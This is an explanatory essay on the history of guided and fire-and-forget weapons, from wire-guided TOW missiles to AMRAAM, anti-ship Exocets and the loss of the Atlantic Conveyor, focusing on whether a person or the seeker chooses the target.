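# Fire-and-forget munitions and the 1980s distinction between guided and autonomous weapons

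## How people guided weapons before fire-and-forget

A guided weapon is a missile, bomb or shell that can correct its course after launch. A fire-and-forget weapon is a guided weapon that needs no human action after launch, so whoever fired it can take cover, leave or fire again. In the 1980s Western armies were also developing munitions that would fly to an area, search it with their own sensors and attack a vehicle that no person had seen. Writers of the time called both kinds "autonomous". Officials later distinguished between them more firmly, and that distinction is now used in American policy on autonomous weapons and in international talks about how much control people should keep over the use of force.

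Both developments were responses to an older generation of guided weapons, with which a person stayed involved until the weapon hit. An attack with such a weapon has six steps: detecting an object, identifying it (as an enemy tank, say, and not a friendly one or a tractor), selecting it as the target, launching the weapon, guiding it and hitting the target. With a typical guided weapon of the 1970s, a person carried out every step up to the launch, often with the help of a radar or a magnifying sight, and then helped guide the weapon.

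Target selection is choosing the particular object to attack, and steering is getting the weapon to that object. The two are easy to confuse because the same soldier often does both through the same sight, but engineers can automate either one without the other. Human-supervised guidance is any arrangement in which a person steers the weapon, or keeps marking the target, until impact.

### A wire to the launcher

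Crews of the American TOW (tube-launched, optically tracked, wire-guided) anti-tank missile divide this work between a squad leader and a gunner. The Department of the Army's *TOW Weapon System* (2003), a manual that covers the basic launcher and its successors, sets out the procedure. The squad leader picks the target and describes it to the gunner, adding something like "first tank" if several vehicles are in view. The gunner confirms that he has identified it, lays his crosshairs on the middle of the vehicle and presses the trigger when ordered to fire. He then only has to keep the crosshairs there.

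The gunner of a wire-guided missile keeps the sight on the target while the launcher steers the missile. A lamp in the missile's tail gives off infrared light, and a receiver on the sight measures the angle at which the light arrives, which shows how far the missile has strayed from the gunner's line of sight. Electronics in the launcher turn that error into commands and send them down thin steel wires that unspool behind the missile. The commands move small surfaces on the tail. The gunner makes no allowance for wind or for the target's motion. The Army told gunners to ignore the missile when it came into view, since a gunner who tries to guide it tracks the target worse.

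Because the missile flies along the line of sight, the gunner keeps some control over it until impact. If the tank swerves, he follows it with the sight. In principle he can also move the sight to another vehicle, although a jerky movement may send the missile into the ground. The squad leader can order him to stop tracking. A later version, the TOW 2B, flies just above the line of sight and fires its warhead downward when its sensors detect the shape and magnetic field of a vehicle underneath. This automates the timing of the warhead, but the squad still chooses the vehicle.

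The squad had to stay in the open while it guided the missile. The reference page *Raytheon (Hughes) BGM-71 TOW* gives the missile's speed as about Mach 0.9. At that speed, it would take at least twelve seconds to cover its full range of 3,750 metres. The real flight takes longer because the motor burns out after 1.6 seconds and the missile then coasts. A tank moving at 35 kilometres an hour covers about 120 metres in twelve seconds, which may be enough to get behind a building, so the crew had to judge before firing whether the target would stay visible. The launcher could not fire at a second tank during the flight. The Army expected the enemy to shell TOW positions, and it set off artillery simulators near trainees to teach them not to flinch.

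A ground fire could burn through the guidance wire, and a long stretch of water could short out its signals. On the basic TOW, every tail lamp flashed at the same rate, so launchers less than 300 metres apart could lose control of their missiles, and an enemy who knew the rate could jam the tracker. The TOW 2 dealt with both problems by varying the flashes at random.

### Marking the target with a laser or a radar

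A laser-guided bomb steers itself toward a target that a person marks with a laser. The seeker, a sensor in the bomb's nose, detects the reflected light and supplies the signals that turn the bomb toward the target. Air Power Australia (1981) noted that a forward air controller, who directs strikes from another aircraft, or troops on the ground could mark the target instead of the aircraft dropping the bomb.

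American crews first tried laser-guided bombs in combat in 1968. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *USAF Target Designators and Precision Guided Munitions*, almost half of those dropped in Southeast Asia hit the target directly and most of the others landed within 25 feet. The seeker responds to a spot of laser light and cannot identify the object the spot falls on. Whoever holds the laser chooses that object, and can shift the point of impact by moving the spot while the bomb falls, as far as the bomb can still turn.

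Laser guidance needs clear air. In *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, Watts (2007) gives this as one reason the US Air Force was slow to emphasise laser-guided bombs for Europe after Vietnam. He suggests another was that the fighter community prized pilots' skill at dive bombing and had little wish to see it replaced.

The Sparrow, the air-to-air missile that American F-4 fighters carried over Vietnam, used semi-active radar guidance. The fighter's radar illuminated the enemy aircraft, and the missile, which had a receiver but no transmitter, homed on the echo. Engineers had designed it in the 1950s, when electronics ran on vacuum tubes, and according to the article *fire and forget* they could not fit a satisfactory transmitter and receiver into the missile. The fighter therefore had to hold its radar on one aircraft until impact. Defense Industry Daily's *AMRAAM*, a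 history of the later missile that carries its own radar, notes that enemy fighters had missiles too, so a pilot who was not free to manoeuvre often had to break the radar lock and give up his shot, or be killed.

Target identification, as well as steering, limited the Sparrow. In theory, F-4 crews in a head-on encounter could fire it from more than 20 nautical miles, well beyond sight. But Watts counts 56 kills from 612 launch attempts in Southeast Asia, and only two of those kills came from beyond visual range. The main reason was that most crews could detect an aircraft on radar but couldn't tell whose it was, and they were afraid of shooting down their own side. In one incident over North Vietnam, an F-4 pilot had a full radar lock on an aircraft that controllers had declared hostile but did not fire, and the aircraft turned out to be American.

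A case from May 1972 shows that guidance could take a missile to an aircraft other than the one the crew had selected. One F-4 flew ahead of its formation to identify by eye an aircraft at which another F-4 was to fire a Sparrow. The shooter's radar then shifted its lock from the enemy MiG to the F-4 ahead, and the missile apparently brought that F-4 down. The homing itself worked, since the missile went where the radar pointed.

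### A camera in the nose

A weapon with a television camera in its nose can send back a picture of what lies ahead of it. The US Air Force began developing one such weapon, the GBU-15 glide bomb, in 1974 and had it in service by 1983. The U.S. Air Force's *GBU-15 Guided Bomb Unit* describes two ways of using it. In the direct mode, the pilot locks the seeker on to a target before release and then leaves, which is already fire-and-forget. In the indirect mode, the crew releases the bomb, searches for the target by remote control, and then either locks the seeker on to it or flies the bomb in by hand. A person still selects the target in this mode, but after launch instead of before it as usual.

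Some weapons with cameras steered themselves. The US Navy's Walleye bomb of 1967 had a television tracker that locked on to a sharp contrast in the picture. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the weather and the kinds of targets found in Vietnam often made it fail.

In its indirect mode, the GBU-15 gave the operator more than laser or wire guidance did, because the view improved as the bomb closed in. A weapons officer who saw that he had the wrong building could still steer the bomb to the right one or into an empty field. This depended on a two-way radio link, and an enemy who jammed it cut off both the picture and the steering. The Federation of American Scientists' *AN/AXQ-14 Data Link System* dates the link's first production set to April 1982 and notes that a second aircraft could also control the bomb.

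The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, reviewed this class of weapons in *Technology Issues* (1987) under the heading "man in the loop". It found that the weapons were accurate to within metres, the technology was mature, and a missile cost very roughly $100,000. A human operator could also avoid many of the decoys and confusing backgrounds that could fool an automatic sensor. The drawbacks came mostly from distance. Ranges ran to tens of kilometres, most of the weapons needed a clear line of sight to the target, and most of those launched from the air required the aircraft to fly close and stay there until the missile arrived. Engineers were working on radio links that resisted jamming and on fibre-optic cables for missiles fired from the ground. At long range, though, the controlling aircraft would still have to be in the right place at the right time, with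 a clear line of sight to the missile.

### NATO's problem with the second wave

Distance mattered most in Central Europe. NATO expected the Warsaw Pact, the opposing Soviet-led alliance, to attack with superior numbers and send its armoured forces forward in successive waves, or echelons. The *Summary* (1987) of the same congressional study describes how a single defending division might hold off the first one or two divisions sent against it. Already depleted, and with no time to recover between attacks, it might then face a fresh division of the same army, followed by the leading troops of the next army. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, warned several times that within a few days of such an attack he would have to ask political leaders for permission to use nuclear weapons.

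The alliance had little room to change this. Its members were unlikely to pay for many more divisions. Sending armies deep into the East would have contradicted NATO's defensive purpose, and West German opinion would not accept giving up West German territory to gain time. Tegnelia, who was responsible for conventional initiatives at the Pentagon, considered similar options in *Emerging Technology for Conventional Deterrence* (1985). He wrote that matching the Pact gun for gun would require the United States to bring back the draft. He concluded that the only workable course was to give the existing forces better weapons, which he hoped the microprocessor would make possible.

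The resulting plan, follow-on forces attack, was to hit the later waves with aircraft, rockets and missiles while they were still on their way to the front, so that fewer arrived and those that did came late. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the reasoning was that if the plan worked, the front would hold and the Warsaw Pact would be the side that had to decide whether to resort to nuclear weapons.

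Rogers called this "raising the nuclear threshold", and many people doubted it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Two Paths to Stability in Europe* (1984) argued that no conventional build-up could assure NATO of meeting every military contingency, and that long-range missiles, even without nuclear warheads, might make a crisis more dangerous by making a crippling first strike possible. It also pointed out that the US Department of Energy was developing a nuclear warhead for one of the missiles that supporters advertised as a way to depend less on nuclear weapons. The Federation preferred to negotiate mutual withdrawals.

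Other critics attacked the military logic. Some thought that the Soviet Union would put most of its strength into the first wave, leaving little behind it to hit. Tegnelia replied that there were only so many roads and bridges, so part of the force would always have to wait. The *Summary* adds that moving everything forward before the war risked giving NATO enough warning to mobilise as well. That answers the objection reasonably well. A harder objection was that there would be too many vehicles on the roads for NATO to destroy enough of them to matter. The West Germans worried that the plan would draw money away from the fighting at the border, which was their first concern.

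No war tested the claim about nuclear use, but the plan exposed the limits of existing guided weapons. A TOW missile could hit one vehicle at a time, at up to 3,750 metres. NATO's armaments directors had approved a list of capabilities for ranges out to 150 kilometres, against columns that nobody at the launcher would be able to see. Aircraft could fly that far, but a crew holding a laser on a single tank would have to stay amid very heavy air defences. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, planners wanted a way to hit moving Soviet tanks, especially in the rear, and ideally at night and in bad weather. Lasers and television cameras worked worst in those conditions.

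According to Watts, a person who can see the target can make up for not knowing exactly where it is, but once that person is far away, someone has to supply a precise location or the weapon has to send back a picture. If the targets are numerous or scattered over a large area, the operator becomes the bottleneck again. Designers could automate the steering and let the operator choose the target, or they could automate both. The developers of smart submunitions automated both, with small munitions that would be released over an area and each look for a vehicle to attack.

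## Fire-and-forget weapons aimed at a target a person picked

A fire-and-forget weapon can steer itself while the person who fires it still chooses the target. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) defines such munitions as ones that home by themselves on a target or aimpoint that a human operator has selected. Robert Work was previously the Pentagon's second-ranking official.

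The usual method is lock-on before launch, in which the seeker is already tracking the chosen target when the weapon leaves the aircraft or launcher. The operator can therefore check which object the seeker is tracking before firing.

### How a seeker locks on

The Maverick is an American missile for attacking tanks and other ground targets from aircraft. According to *Raytheon (Hughes) AGM-65 Maverick*, development began in 1965 and the US Air Force received its first production missiles in August 1972. The first model has a television camera in its nose, and the pilot sees the camera's picture on a small cockpit screen.

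The pilot turns the aircraft toward a vehicle, moves crosshairs over it on the screen and commands the seeker to lock on. In early seekers, the tracker is a fairly crude circuit. The camera scans the scene line by line, and the circuit stores the position of a sharp change in brightness, such as where a dark tank meets a pale road. A box appears around that spot on the screen. If the box is on a shadow or a bush, the pilot can try again. Once he accepts a lock, the tracker uses only a small window of the picture around the stored spot. It measures how far the spot has moved in each new picture, and motors turn the camera to centre it again.

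The pilot then fires, and the tracker keeps following the spot without him. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, says he can take evasive action or attack another target immediately. An aircraft can carry up to four Mavericks.

A television camera needs daylight and contrast. By 1983 the Air Force hoped to buy 60,000 of a newer Maverick that forms its picture from heat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Many Battles of Maverick* (1983) explains that this infrared tracker can lock on to objects hotter or colder than their surroundings, including a vehicle that has not run for hours. A tank often stands out more sharply from the landscape in the dark. One general said that without such a weapon, the Air Force would be out of the fight for an average of twenty hours a day in a European winter.

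But the seeker's view was only three degrees wide, or about 420 metres across at a distance of eight kilometres, and the pilot could halve it for more detail. Critics compared it to looking through a drinking straw. Pilots therefore relied on briefings, ground controllers or other sensors to get them to the right place. Auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), which worked for the US Congress, found that the F-16 had no aid for pointing the infrared Maverick at a target, so its pilot had to match what he saw out of the window to a heat image.

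The pilot also had to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine stated that neither the Maverick nor any other device could do this at a reasonable distance, and that target selection was the pilot's responsibility. Major Nick Nicolai, who flew many of the tests, said he would look at the tanks' shape, where they were pointing, and how they were positioned relative to one another.

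The Sidewinder, a short-range missile for shooting down aircraft, needs an even less capable tracker, which only has to follow a source of heat such as a jet engine. The pilot points his aircraft at the target until the seeker locks on, and then fires. Work dates the missile's first use in combat to 1958. That year, as Young recounts in *Freedom's Flying Snake*, Chinese Nationalist pilots over the Taiwan Strait faced Communist MiG-17s that could fly faster and higher than their own F-86s. Early Sidewinders had to approach from behind, where the engine was hottest, but by 1984 pilots could fire the newest versions from any direction.

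The Javelin brought the same procedure to infantry in the mid-1990s. It replaced the Dragon, which its gunner had to guide all the way to the tank. The U.S. Army set out the steps in a 2013 training circular. The gunner studies the vehicle through a thermal sight on the launcher, decides what it is and whether he can engage it, and only then switches on the missile's own seeker. He adjusts the height and width of the flashing brackets on the display until they frame the vehicle, then holds down a trigger to lock on. When the brackets and crosshairs stop flashing, the seeker is tracking, and he pulls a second trigger to fire. By default the missile climbs and comes down on the top of the tank, where the armour is usually thinner.

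According to the circular, the seeker's picture is less detailed than the launcher's. The Army considered this acceptable because the gunner identifies the target with the launcher's better sight before he uses the seeker, which only has to keep track of it.

### Steering by the line of sight

Most homing missiles use some form of proportional navigation, in which the missile turns at a rate proportional to how fast the line of sight, the imaginary line from the missile to the target, is rotating. These turns keep the target's bearing nearly constant as the missile approaches, which puts the two on a collision course. A missile that always flew straight at a moving target would end up chasing it from behind. Sailors use the same geometry to avoid collisions, since two ships will collide if they are getting closer and the bearing between them does not change.

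Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd (2010), in *Basic Principles of Homing Guidance*, give the rule as:

*a = N × V × ω*

Here *a* is the missile's sideways acceleration, *V* is the speed at which missile and target are closing, and *ω* is the rotation rate of the line of sight, in radians per second. The designer picks the constant *N*, which has to be greater than 2 because the line of sight tends to rotate faster as the distance shrinks. A value of 2 would hold the rotation rate steady, and a larger value makes it fall toward zero.

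Suppose a missile flying at 300 metres a second is pointing straight at a tank 3 kilometres away, and the tank is crossing its path at 10 metres a second. The line of sight rotates at 10 ÷ 3,000, or about 0.0033 radians (a fifth of a degree) per second. With *N* set at 4, the missile accelerates sideways at 4 × 300 × 0.0033, or about 4 metres per second squared, a little under half the pull of gravity. It turns until it points just under two degrees ahead of the tank. Its sideways speed then matches the tank's, so the line of sight stops rotating and the missile flies straight. It meets the tank about 100 metres from where the tank started. If the tank brakes, the line of sight begins to rotate again and the missile turns to correct.

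The seeker supplies the rotation rate almost as a by-product, because the motors that keep it pointed at the target turn it at roughly the same rate as the line of sight rotates. A radar seeker can also measure the closing speed. This is difficult with an infrared seeker, so designers have to supply the figure in some other way.

The rule uses only how fast the line to the object is rotating and how fast the distance is shrinking, not what the object is, so the missile would steer toward a bush by the same calculation. Whatever put the tracker on the object determines the target. For a missile that homes on a reflected beam, this is largely the source of the beam, as Palumbo (2010) points out in *Guest Editor's Introduction*. For a Maverick or a Javelin, it is the person who locked the seeker on, and the choice becomes final when that person fires.

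### What the crew gains

A missile flying at 300 metres a second takes 10 seconds to cover 3 kilometres. A crew that has to mark each target until impact spends 40 seconds marking to hit four tanks, plus the time to find and aim at each one. If finding and aiming takes 5 seconds per tank, the crew is in the open for 60 seconds, until the fourth missile lands.

With fire-and-forget missiles, a crew that still takes 5 seconds to aim and lock on each one can fire all four in 20 seconds and take cover. The fourth missile lands at 30 seconds. If locking on took 15 seconds a shot instead of 5, the crew would be back to 60 seconds in the open. The crew doesn't have to stay exposed while a fire-and-forget missile is in flight, so these missiles help most when the flight is long and locking on is quick.

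The infantry's Javelin missile covers 1,000 metres in about 7 seconds, so a shot at its 2,500-metre range takes over 17 seconds. Defense Industry Daily's *Pilum High* says that gunners using the Dragon, the missile it replaced, had to keep their upper bodies exposed for up to 10 seconds while the launch flash showed the enemy where they were. But the Javelin's seeker works only when very cold, and the same article says the guidance system can take 30 seconds or more to get ready. This delay matters little if the gunner can wait behind cover, but it may be a serious problem if he meets a tank unexpectedly.

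### AMRAAM, at three times the price

Fighter pilots had an especially strong reason to want fire-and-forget missiles, because the Sparrow limited them to one target at a time and American planners expected to be outnumbered. The Advanced Medium Range Air-to-Air Missile (AMRAAM) was meant to let them attack several aircraft at once. *Fire-and-forget tactical missiles* (DeMeis, 1984), a survey in the trade magazine *Aerospace America*, treated AMRAAM as the most prominent of the new weapons and used "autonomous" for the whole class.

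By the 1980s, microelectronics were small enough for Hughes, the manufacturer, to fit a complete radar, with both transmitter and receiver, into the missile's nose. At 327 pounds, the missile was still lighter than the 514-pound Sparrow. In a long-range shot, the pilot picks an aircraft on his own radar and fires. The missile first flies toward the point where the target should be on inertial guidance, using gyroscopes and motion sensors to keep track of its own position. Near that point, it switches on its own radar, finds the target and homes on it.

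The weak point was the prediction of the target's position. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second could be more than 3 kilometres from its expected position 10 seconds after a sharp turn to one side. If the fighter detected the turn, it could use its radar to send the missile corrections. DeMeis called the result a "fire-and-sometimes-forget bird". In a close fight, the pilot could have the missile use its own radar from the start. If the enemy was jamming, the missile could home on the jammer.

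At long range, the pilot chooses the target aircraft before launch, but AMRAAM's seeker finds it only afterward. The pilot still has to know whose aircraft it is, a problem that kept most Sparrow crews over Vietnam from firing beyond visual range. DeMeis wrote that the new missiles would face the same limit without a reliable electronic means of telling friend from foe.

AMRAAM's published price was $340,000 per missile, over three times that of a Sparrow. This looks reasonable given the Sparrow's record in Vietnam, where about one launch attempt in eleven brought a kill. At a third of AMRAAM's price, eleven Sparrows would cost over $1.2 million, so AMRAAM would have to succeed only a little more than a quarter of the time to match their cost per kill. But the Sparrow of 1984 was better than the one used in Vietnam. Watts writes that a later version with solid-state electronics proved very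 effective in the 1991 Gulf War. Some in the Navy talked of giving the Sparrow its own radar transmitter, which might have saved development money.

There was also little evidence yet that AMRAAM worked. No production-standard missile had flown when DeMeis wrote, and he warned that the Air Force might order them in quantity before testing was complete. Around 1988 GAO reported that the Air Force had changed the conditions of some tests in ways that made success more likely. GAO thought these changes, along with delays and other test problems, had raised the risk of putting unreliable missiles into service.

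### The case against it in ground attack

Chuck McKinley, a vice president of the missile manufacturer Vought, doubted that fire-and-forget was often worth its cost against targets on the ground. He accepted that air combat was somewhat different, since a fighter is exposed anyway and has several enemies to deal with. By DeMeis's account, he argued that the aim is for the crew to survive, and that a fire-and-forget seeker is only one way to achieve that. His example was a hypothetical mobile laser powerful enough to destroy a target instantly. It would not be fire-and-forget, since someone would have to aim it throughout, but its crew would be exposed only very briefly. He thought a very fast missile could come close to this at a reasonable cost.

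McKinley ran Vought's hypervelocity missile business, so he was recommending his own product. His argument holds up to a point. A missile five times as fast as the one in the example above would cover 3 kilometres in 2 seconds. With 5 seconds of aiming per shot, a crew firing four supervised missiles would spend 28 seconds in the open, against 20 with fire-and-forget missiles, but would hit the last target slightly sooner. Watts notes that American tank crews, who made a similar choice, still relied on guns in 2007 because a fast unguided shell was accurate enough against other tanks at up to 3,000 or 4,000 metres. But the advantage of speed shrinks with distance, and a crew firing a fast missile would still need to see the target until the missile hit.

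Another of DeMeis's sources, an unnamed programme manager, held almost the opposite view. He expected the biggest change to come in the Army's anti-tank missiles, because soldiers could hide a launcher, whereas carrying an AMRAAM did not make a fighter harder to see. DeMeis concluded that the case was clear in the air but debatable on the ground.

Much of the debate was about the cost of the seeker. The infrared Maverick was heading for about $100,000 each, and a former Air Force general told DeMeis that it was good value for supporting troops in contact with the enemy but not for destroying a truck in the rear. Locking on before launch kept the price down. The general said the ability to lock on after launch had made another missile, the cancelled Wasp, too expensive. But locking on before launch put the pilot at some risk, because he might have to climb into view of enemy guns and point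 his aircraft almost directly at the tank. A targeting pod could remove that restriction by aiming the infrared Maverick's seeker for him, but the pod was late and over budget, which the general blamed on a requirement that it distinguish trucks from tanks.

The Javelin later ran into the same difficulty. GAO's *Javelin Antitank Weapon* (1992) reported that the programme's estimated cost had risen from $7.6 billion to $11.9 billion in about two years. Much of the rise came from stretching out production, but the missile's heat-sensing chip had also caused delays. Each chip cost about $63,000 during development, and the Pentagon needed the average to fall to $12,500 for the missile to remain worth buying.

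The Air Force preferred the infrared Maverick to the laser-guided version that the Marine Corps was buying, even though the laser model had hit its target in all 15 test shots and the infrared model in 20 of 26. It planned to buy none of the laser missiles for itself, mainly because someone would have to keep the laser on the target until impact.

### When the tracker goes wrong

By 1983 crews, most of them Israeli, had fired 100 television Mavericks in combat, and 87 were direct hits. The missile could still lose its target because its tracker stored so little. A tank stands out against a pale road, but that contrast may disappear when the tank drives into brush. The tracked spot also fills more of the picture as the missile gets close, and early trackers of this type could wander within the spot. In one early test, a Maverick stopped tracking a tank and flew into a bush.

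Lieutenant General Lawrence Skantze, who ran Air Force research and development, admitted that heat from cannon fire and hot rocks could also fool the infrared tracker in the late 1970s. Engineers then replaced the analogue tracker with a digital one, and he called the earlier trouble "ancient history". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the tracker had lost its target more often than it had locked on to the wrong thing, and the new design had fixed that problem. Of the six failures in the 26 launches, only two involved guidance. The others came from bad solder joints, a wiring fault and a software error.

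GAO objected that the pilots had flown over the same small test ranges until they knew the landmarks, and had been briefed on what to look for. The Air Force replied that in a war they would also fly repeatedly over the same area after detailed briefings. That is a fair answer about finding targets. It does less to show how the tracker would perform on a real battlefield, although the Air Force said it had tested with smoke, countermeasures and burning wrecks. In February 1985 the Los Angeles Times' *Maverick Makes Perfect Score* reported on 11 further tests that Hughes had disclosed from a larger series, whose overall success rate was classified. A Pentagon official told DeMeis that expense was part of the problem, since the services couldn't afford to fire enough of the new weapons to build confidence in them.

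If a tracker jumps to another object, nobody can call the missile back. Air Combat Command states that if one laser-guided model of the Maverick loses the laser spot after launch, it flies up and over the target, so a person who notices a mistake in time can make it miss. The infrared model gives a person no such control. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the US government on weapons, proposed a remedy for satellite-guided bombs in *How Smart Have Weapons Become?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003). They would explode in the air if their guidance failed, or if surveillance showed a civilian bus approaching the target. The second feature would need a radio link to the weapon, which is one of the things fire-and-forget designers were trying to avoid.

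How much this matters depends on what the crew could have noticed in the last ten seconds. An operator can use those seconds to stop an attack if a bus comes into view, but they are less likely to help if he misidentified the target from the start. That mistake was common. GAO cited a Pentagon report on the 1991 Gulf War which found that American and allied fire had destroyed or damaged more Bradley fighting vehicles than the enemy had. It also accounted for all nine M1A1 tanks that the Army permanently lost. The Javelin was still in development and caused none of these losses.

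Even so, the Army required the Javelin's sight only to let a gunner tell broad categories apart, such as tanks and trucks. It had no requirement for distinguishing friend from foe and did not plan to test for it. It was also considering a less sharp picture to save money. GAO's *Army Acquisition*, a 1994 report, added that a gunner's ability to identify a vehicle depended on the weather, the distance and his training. He could not correct the missile after firing, so he had to identify the target correctly beforehand.

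### Drones that finish the attack alone

The closest current counterpart is a type of small attack drone that came into use in the war in Ukraine, which the operator flies by watching video from its camera. The radio link often fails in the last few hundred metres because the enemy is jamming it or the drone has dropped behind trees or buildings. By 2025, some of these drones carried software for this last stretch. The operator marks a vehicle on the screen, the software tracks that part of the picture from frame to frame, and the drone keeps flying toward the vehicle even after the link fails.

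With these drones too, a person selects the target and the machine only steers. Unlike a Maverick pilot, the operator selects the target while the weapon is in flight, as the crew of a GBU-15 glide bomb could. He can also cancel the attack while the link lasts. Once the link fails, he has no more control than a pilot who has fired a Maverick, and a vehicle that crosses in front of the target may draw the tracker away. Many such drones cost a few thousand dollars or less, so an army can afford to lose more of them to bad locks than it could $100,000 missiles.

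## Missiles that lock on after launch

A missile that locks on after launch flies to an area first, and its seeker then finds something to track. A pilot who fires an AMRAAM at long range chooses an aircraft before launch, but the missile's seeker finds it only near the end of the flight. Anti-ship missiles have worked in a similar way since the 1950s, because they can fly beyond the range of a ship's radar. The acquisition basket is the area where the seeker can detect a target once it switches on. The operator may intend to hit a particular ship, but the missile attacks whichever object in the basket its seeker locks on to.

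### Firing beyond the horizon

The Soviet Styx was an early missile of this kind. Watts gives its range as 45 kilometres, but the curve of the Earth limited the radar on the small boats that carried it to about 35 kilometres. Soviet designers therefore gave the missile an autopilot. The crew fired it along a bearing from another sensor or an observer, and a radar in its nose took over once it was close to the target.

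In October 1967 Egyptian missile boats fired four Styx missiles at the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*. Three hit, and the ship sank. It was patrolling alone off Port Said, so the seekers had only one warship to find. In the 1973 war, Egyptian and Syrian boats fired about 52 Styx missiles at Israeli boats and sank none. Off the Syrian port of Latakia, the Israelis lured the Syrians into firing at long range, then confused the missiles with false radar signals and chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that reflects radar.

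The American Harpoon, in service from 1977, and the French Exocet are lighter and fly just above the waves, but they find their targets in much the same way. The crew gives the missile a position for the target, and the missile flies there on inertial guidance, as an AMRAAM does. The radar in its nose stays off to avoid giving the attack away. At a set point, the radar switches on and sweeps the sea ahead. When it receives an echo that fits the seeker's settings, it locks on and the missile homes on that echo.

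A steel ship on open water reflects radar strongly, which makes it fairly easy to detect, but telling which ship it is is much harder. Defense Update's *Active Radar / Milimeter Wave* explains that a radar seeker homes on the signal it selects as the likely target, which may simply be the strongest one in the area or one with a characteristic pattern. It adds that such seekers are very easy to deceive, and that a person sometimes has to check the target in the last part of the flight, which requires a radio link.

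### How far a ship can go while the missile is in the air

Suppose a ship can move at 15 metres a second, or about 29 knots, and a missile flies toward it at 240 metres a second. The missile takes 417 seconds to cover 100 kilometres. In that time the ship can travel 6.25 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 120 square kilometres. A flight of 450 kilometres takes just over 31 minutes, long enough for the ship to travel 28 kilometres, and the circle then covers about 2,500 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the distance, so a flight four and a half times as long makes it about twenty times as large.

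The circle includes every place the target ship could reach. A crew that knows the target's course can aim ahead of it, and a ship that has not noticed the attack will probably hold its course. But the crew's information is already old when the missile leaves. According to Naval Gazing (2020), a sensor's report typically took several hours to reach the firing ship in the early 1970s, and usually less than an hour once the American targeting system was in operation. If the report is half an hour old at launch, the circle for the 450-kilometre shot grows to about 9,500 square kilometres.

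A larger circle is more likely to have somebody else in it. If other ships lie at random, with an average of *d* ships per square kilometre, the chance that an area *A* contains at least one of them is:

*P* = 1 − e^(−*dA*)

The table below applies this to a quiet sea, with one other ship per 10,000 square kilometres, and a busy one, with one per 1,000. The chances of attacking the wrong ship are based on the assumption that the seeker searches the whole circle and is equally likely to lock on to any ship in it.

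| Missile's flight | Area the target could be in | Quiet sea: another ship in the area | Quiet sea: wrong ship attacked | Busy sea: another ship in the area | Busy sea: wrong ship attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 120 km² | 1% | under 1% | 12% | 6% |
| 450 km | 2,500 km² | 22% | 11% | 92% | 63% |
| 450 km, on a report half an hour old | 9,500 km² | 62% | 36% | over 99% | 90% |

These figures are only illustrative, and real seekers don't choose targets at random. A seeker that homes on the strongest radar echo may do worse than the table shows, since a large freighter can reflect more than a frigate.

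One remedy is to make the basket smaller by switching the seeker on late. A Harpoon, for example, can fly a zigzag path past other ships with its radar off. But the target may then be outside the basket. A basket of 120 square kilometres would cover only about a twentieth of the area in which a ship could be by the end of a 450-kilometre missile flight. A larger basket makes the missile more likely to find its target, but also more likely to find other ships. Better information about where the ships are helps with both problems.

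### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The US Navy faced the worst case of this problem with the anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, which entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983. It carried a 1,000-pound warhead, could fly several hundred miles and travelled at about three quarters of the speed of sound, close to the speed in the example above.

The anti-ship Tomahawk's radar seeker was very similar to the Harpoon's, but the missile had to search a much larger area. *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* describes how it began to weave from side to side some distance before the target's expected position. This used extra fuel, and Naval Gazing puts the missile's effective range at about 250 nautical miles (roughly 460 kilometres), although it could have flown 450 nautical miles in a straight line.

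A missile that attacked the first ship it detected would often have hit the wrong one, so the Tomahawk also had a passive receiver to detect the radars of enemy ships. This could help distinguish a warship from a freighter, as long as the warship's radar was on. A captain who expected an attack could turn his radars off, but that would have made the missile harder to detect.

The Navy gave up this version in the early 1990s without having fired it in combat. According to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the Tomahawk, its life was short because the fleet could not then identify and target ships several hundred miles away. A fast ship could also move a long way during the missile's flight, the history notes. The land-attack Tomahawk avoided these problems because it attacked buildings, and it remained in service for a long time.

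### The loss of the Atlantic Conveyor

Short flights do not always solve the problem. On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine Super Étendard aircraft each fired an Exocet at the British carrier group. According to the official despatch in The London Gazette (1982), the ships had brief warning and took countermeasures, but the attack set fire to the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a merchant ship carrying helicopters and stores for the landing force. The crew abandoned it an hour later. Twelve men died.

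The following April a Member of Parliament asked how the British had deflected missiles aimed at the carrier HMS *Hermes*. The defence minister Peter Blaker replied in a written answer that the Argentines had fired at the group as a whole, and that the ships had used chaff among other standard measures (Hansard, 1983). He added that the missiles' seekers had not found a warship and had instead picked up the *Atlantic Conveyor*, near the limit of their search area.

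A former officer of the ship later pieced together a more detailed account from logs, the official inquiry report and letters from witnesses. Brooks (2022), in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*, describes how the pilots flew in low with their radars off and climbed twice to look for the British ships. On the second climb they saw two large vessels behind a smaller one. They selected the largest, released their missiles within 30 miles of it and turned for home.

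The smaller vessel was the frigate HMS *Ambuscade*. Its crew fired shells filled with chaff to one side of the missiles' path, to give the seekers something else to lock on to. Brooks thinks the seekers switched on about five miles from the expected position of *Hermes* and briefly locked on to chaff. When the missiles came out of the cloud, they had lost their lock and had to search again. *Hermes* was ahead of them and had turned its narrow bow toward them to reflect less radar. The *Atlantic Conveyor* was to their left, side-on. It was smaller than *Hermes*, but from that angle it probably looked larger on radar.

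The merchant ship was also supposed to be end-on, with its strong stern towards any missiles, because it had bombs and fuel stored forward. Instead *Hermes* ordered it on to a heading of 040 degrees, which exposed its side. Brooks considers whether someone deliberately sacrificed the ship, but suggests instead that an order to turn 40 degrees to port, which would have put its stern to the missiles, was garbled. His explanation is plausible and fits the courses in his reconstruction, but he has no record of the order he thinks was intended.

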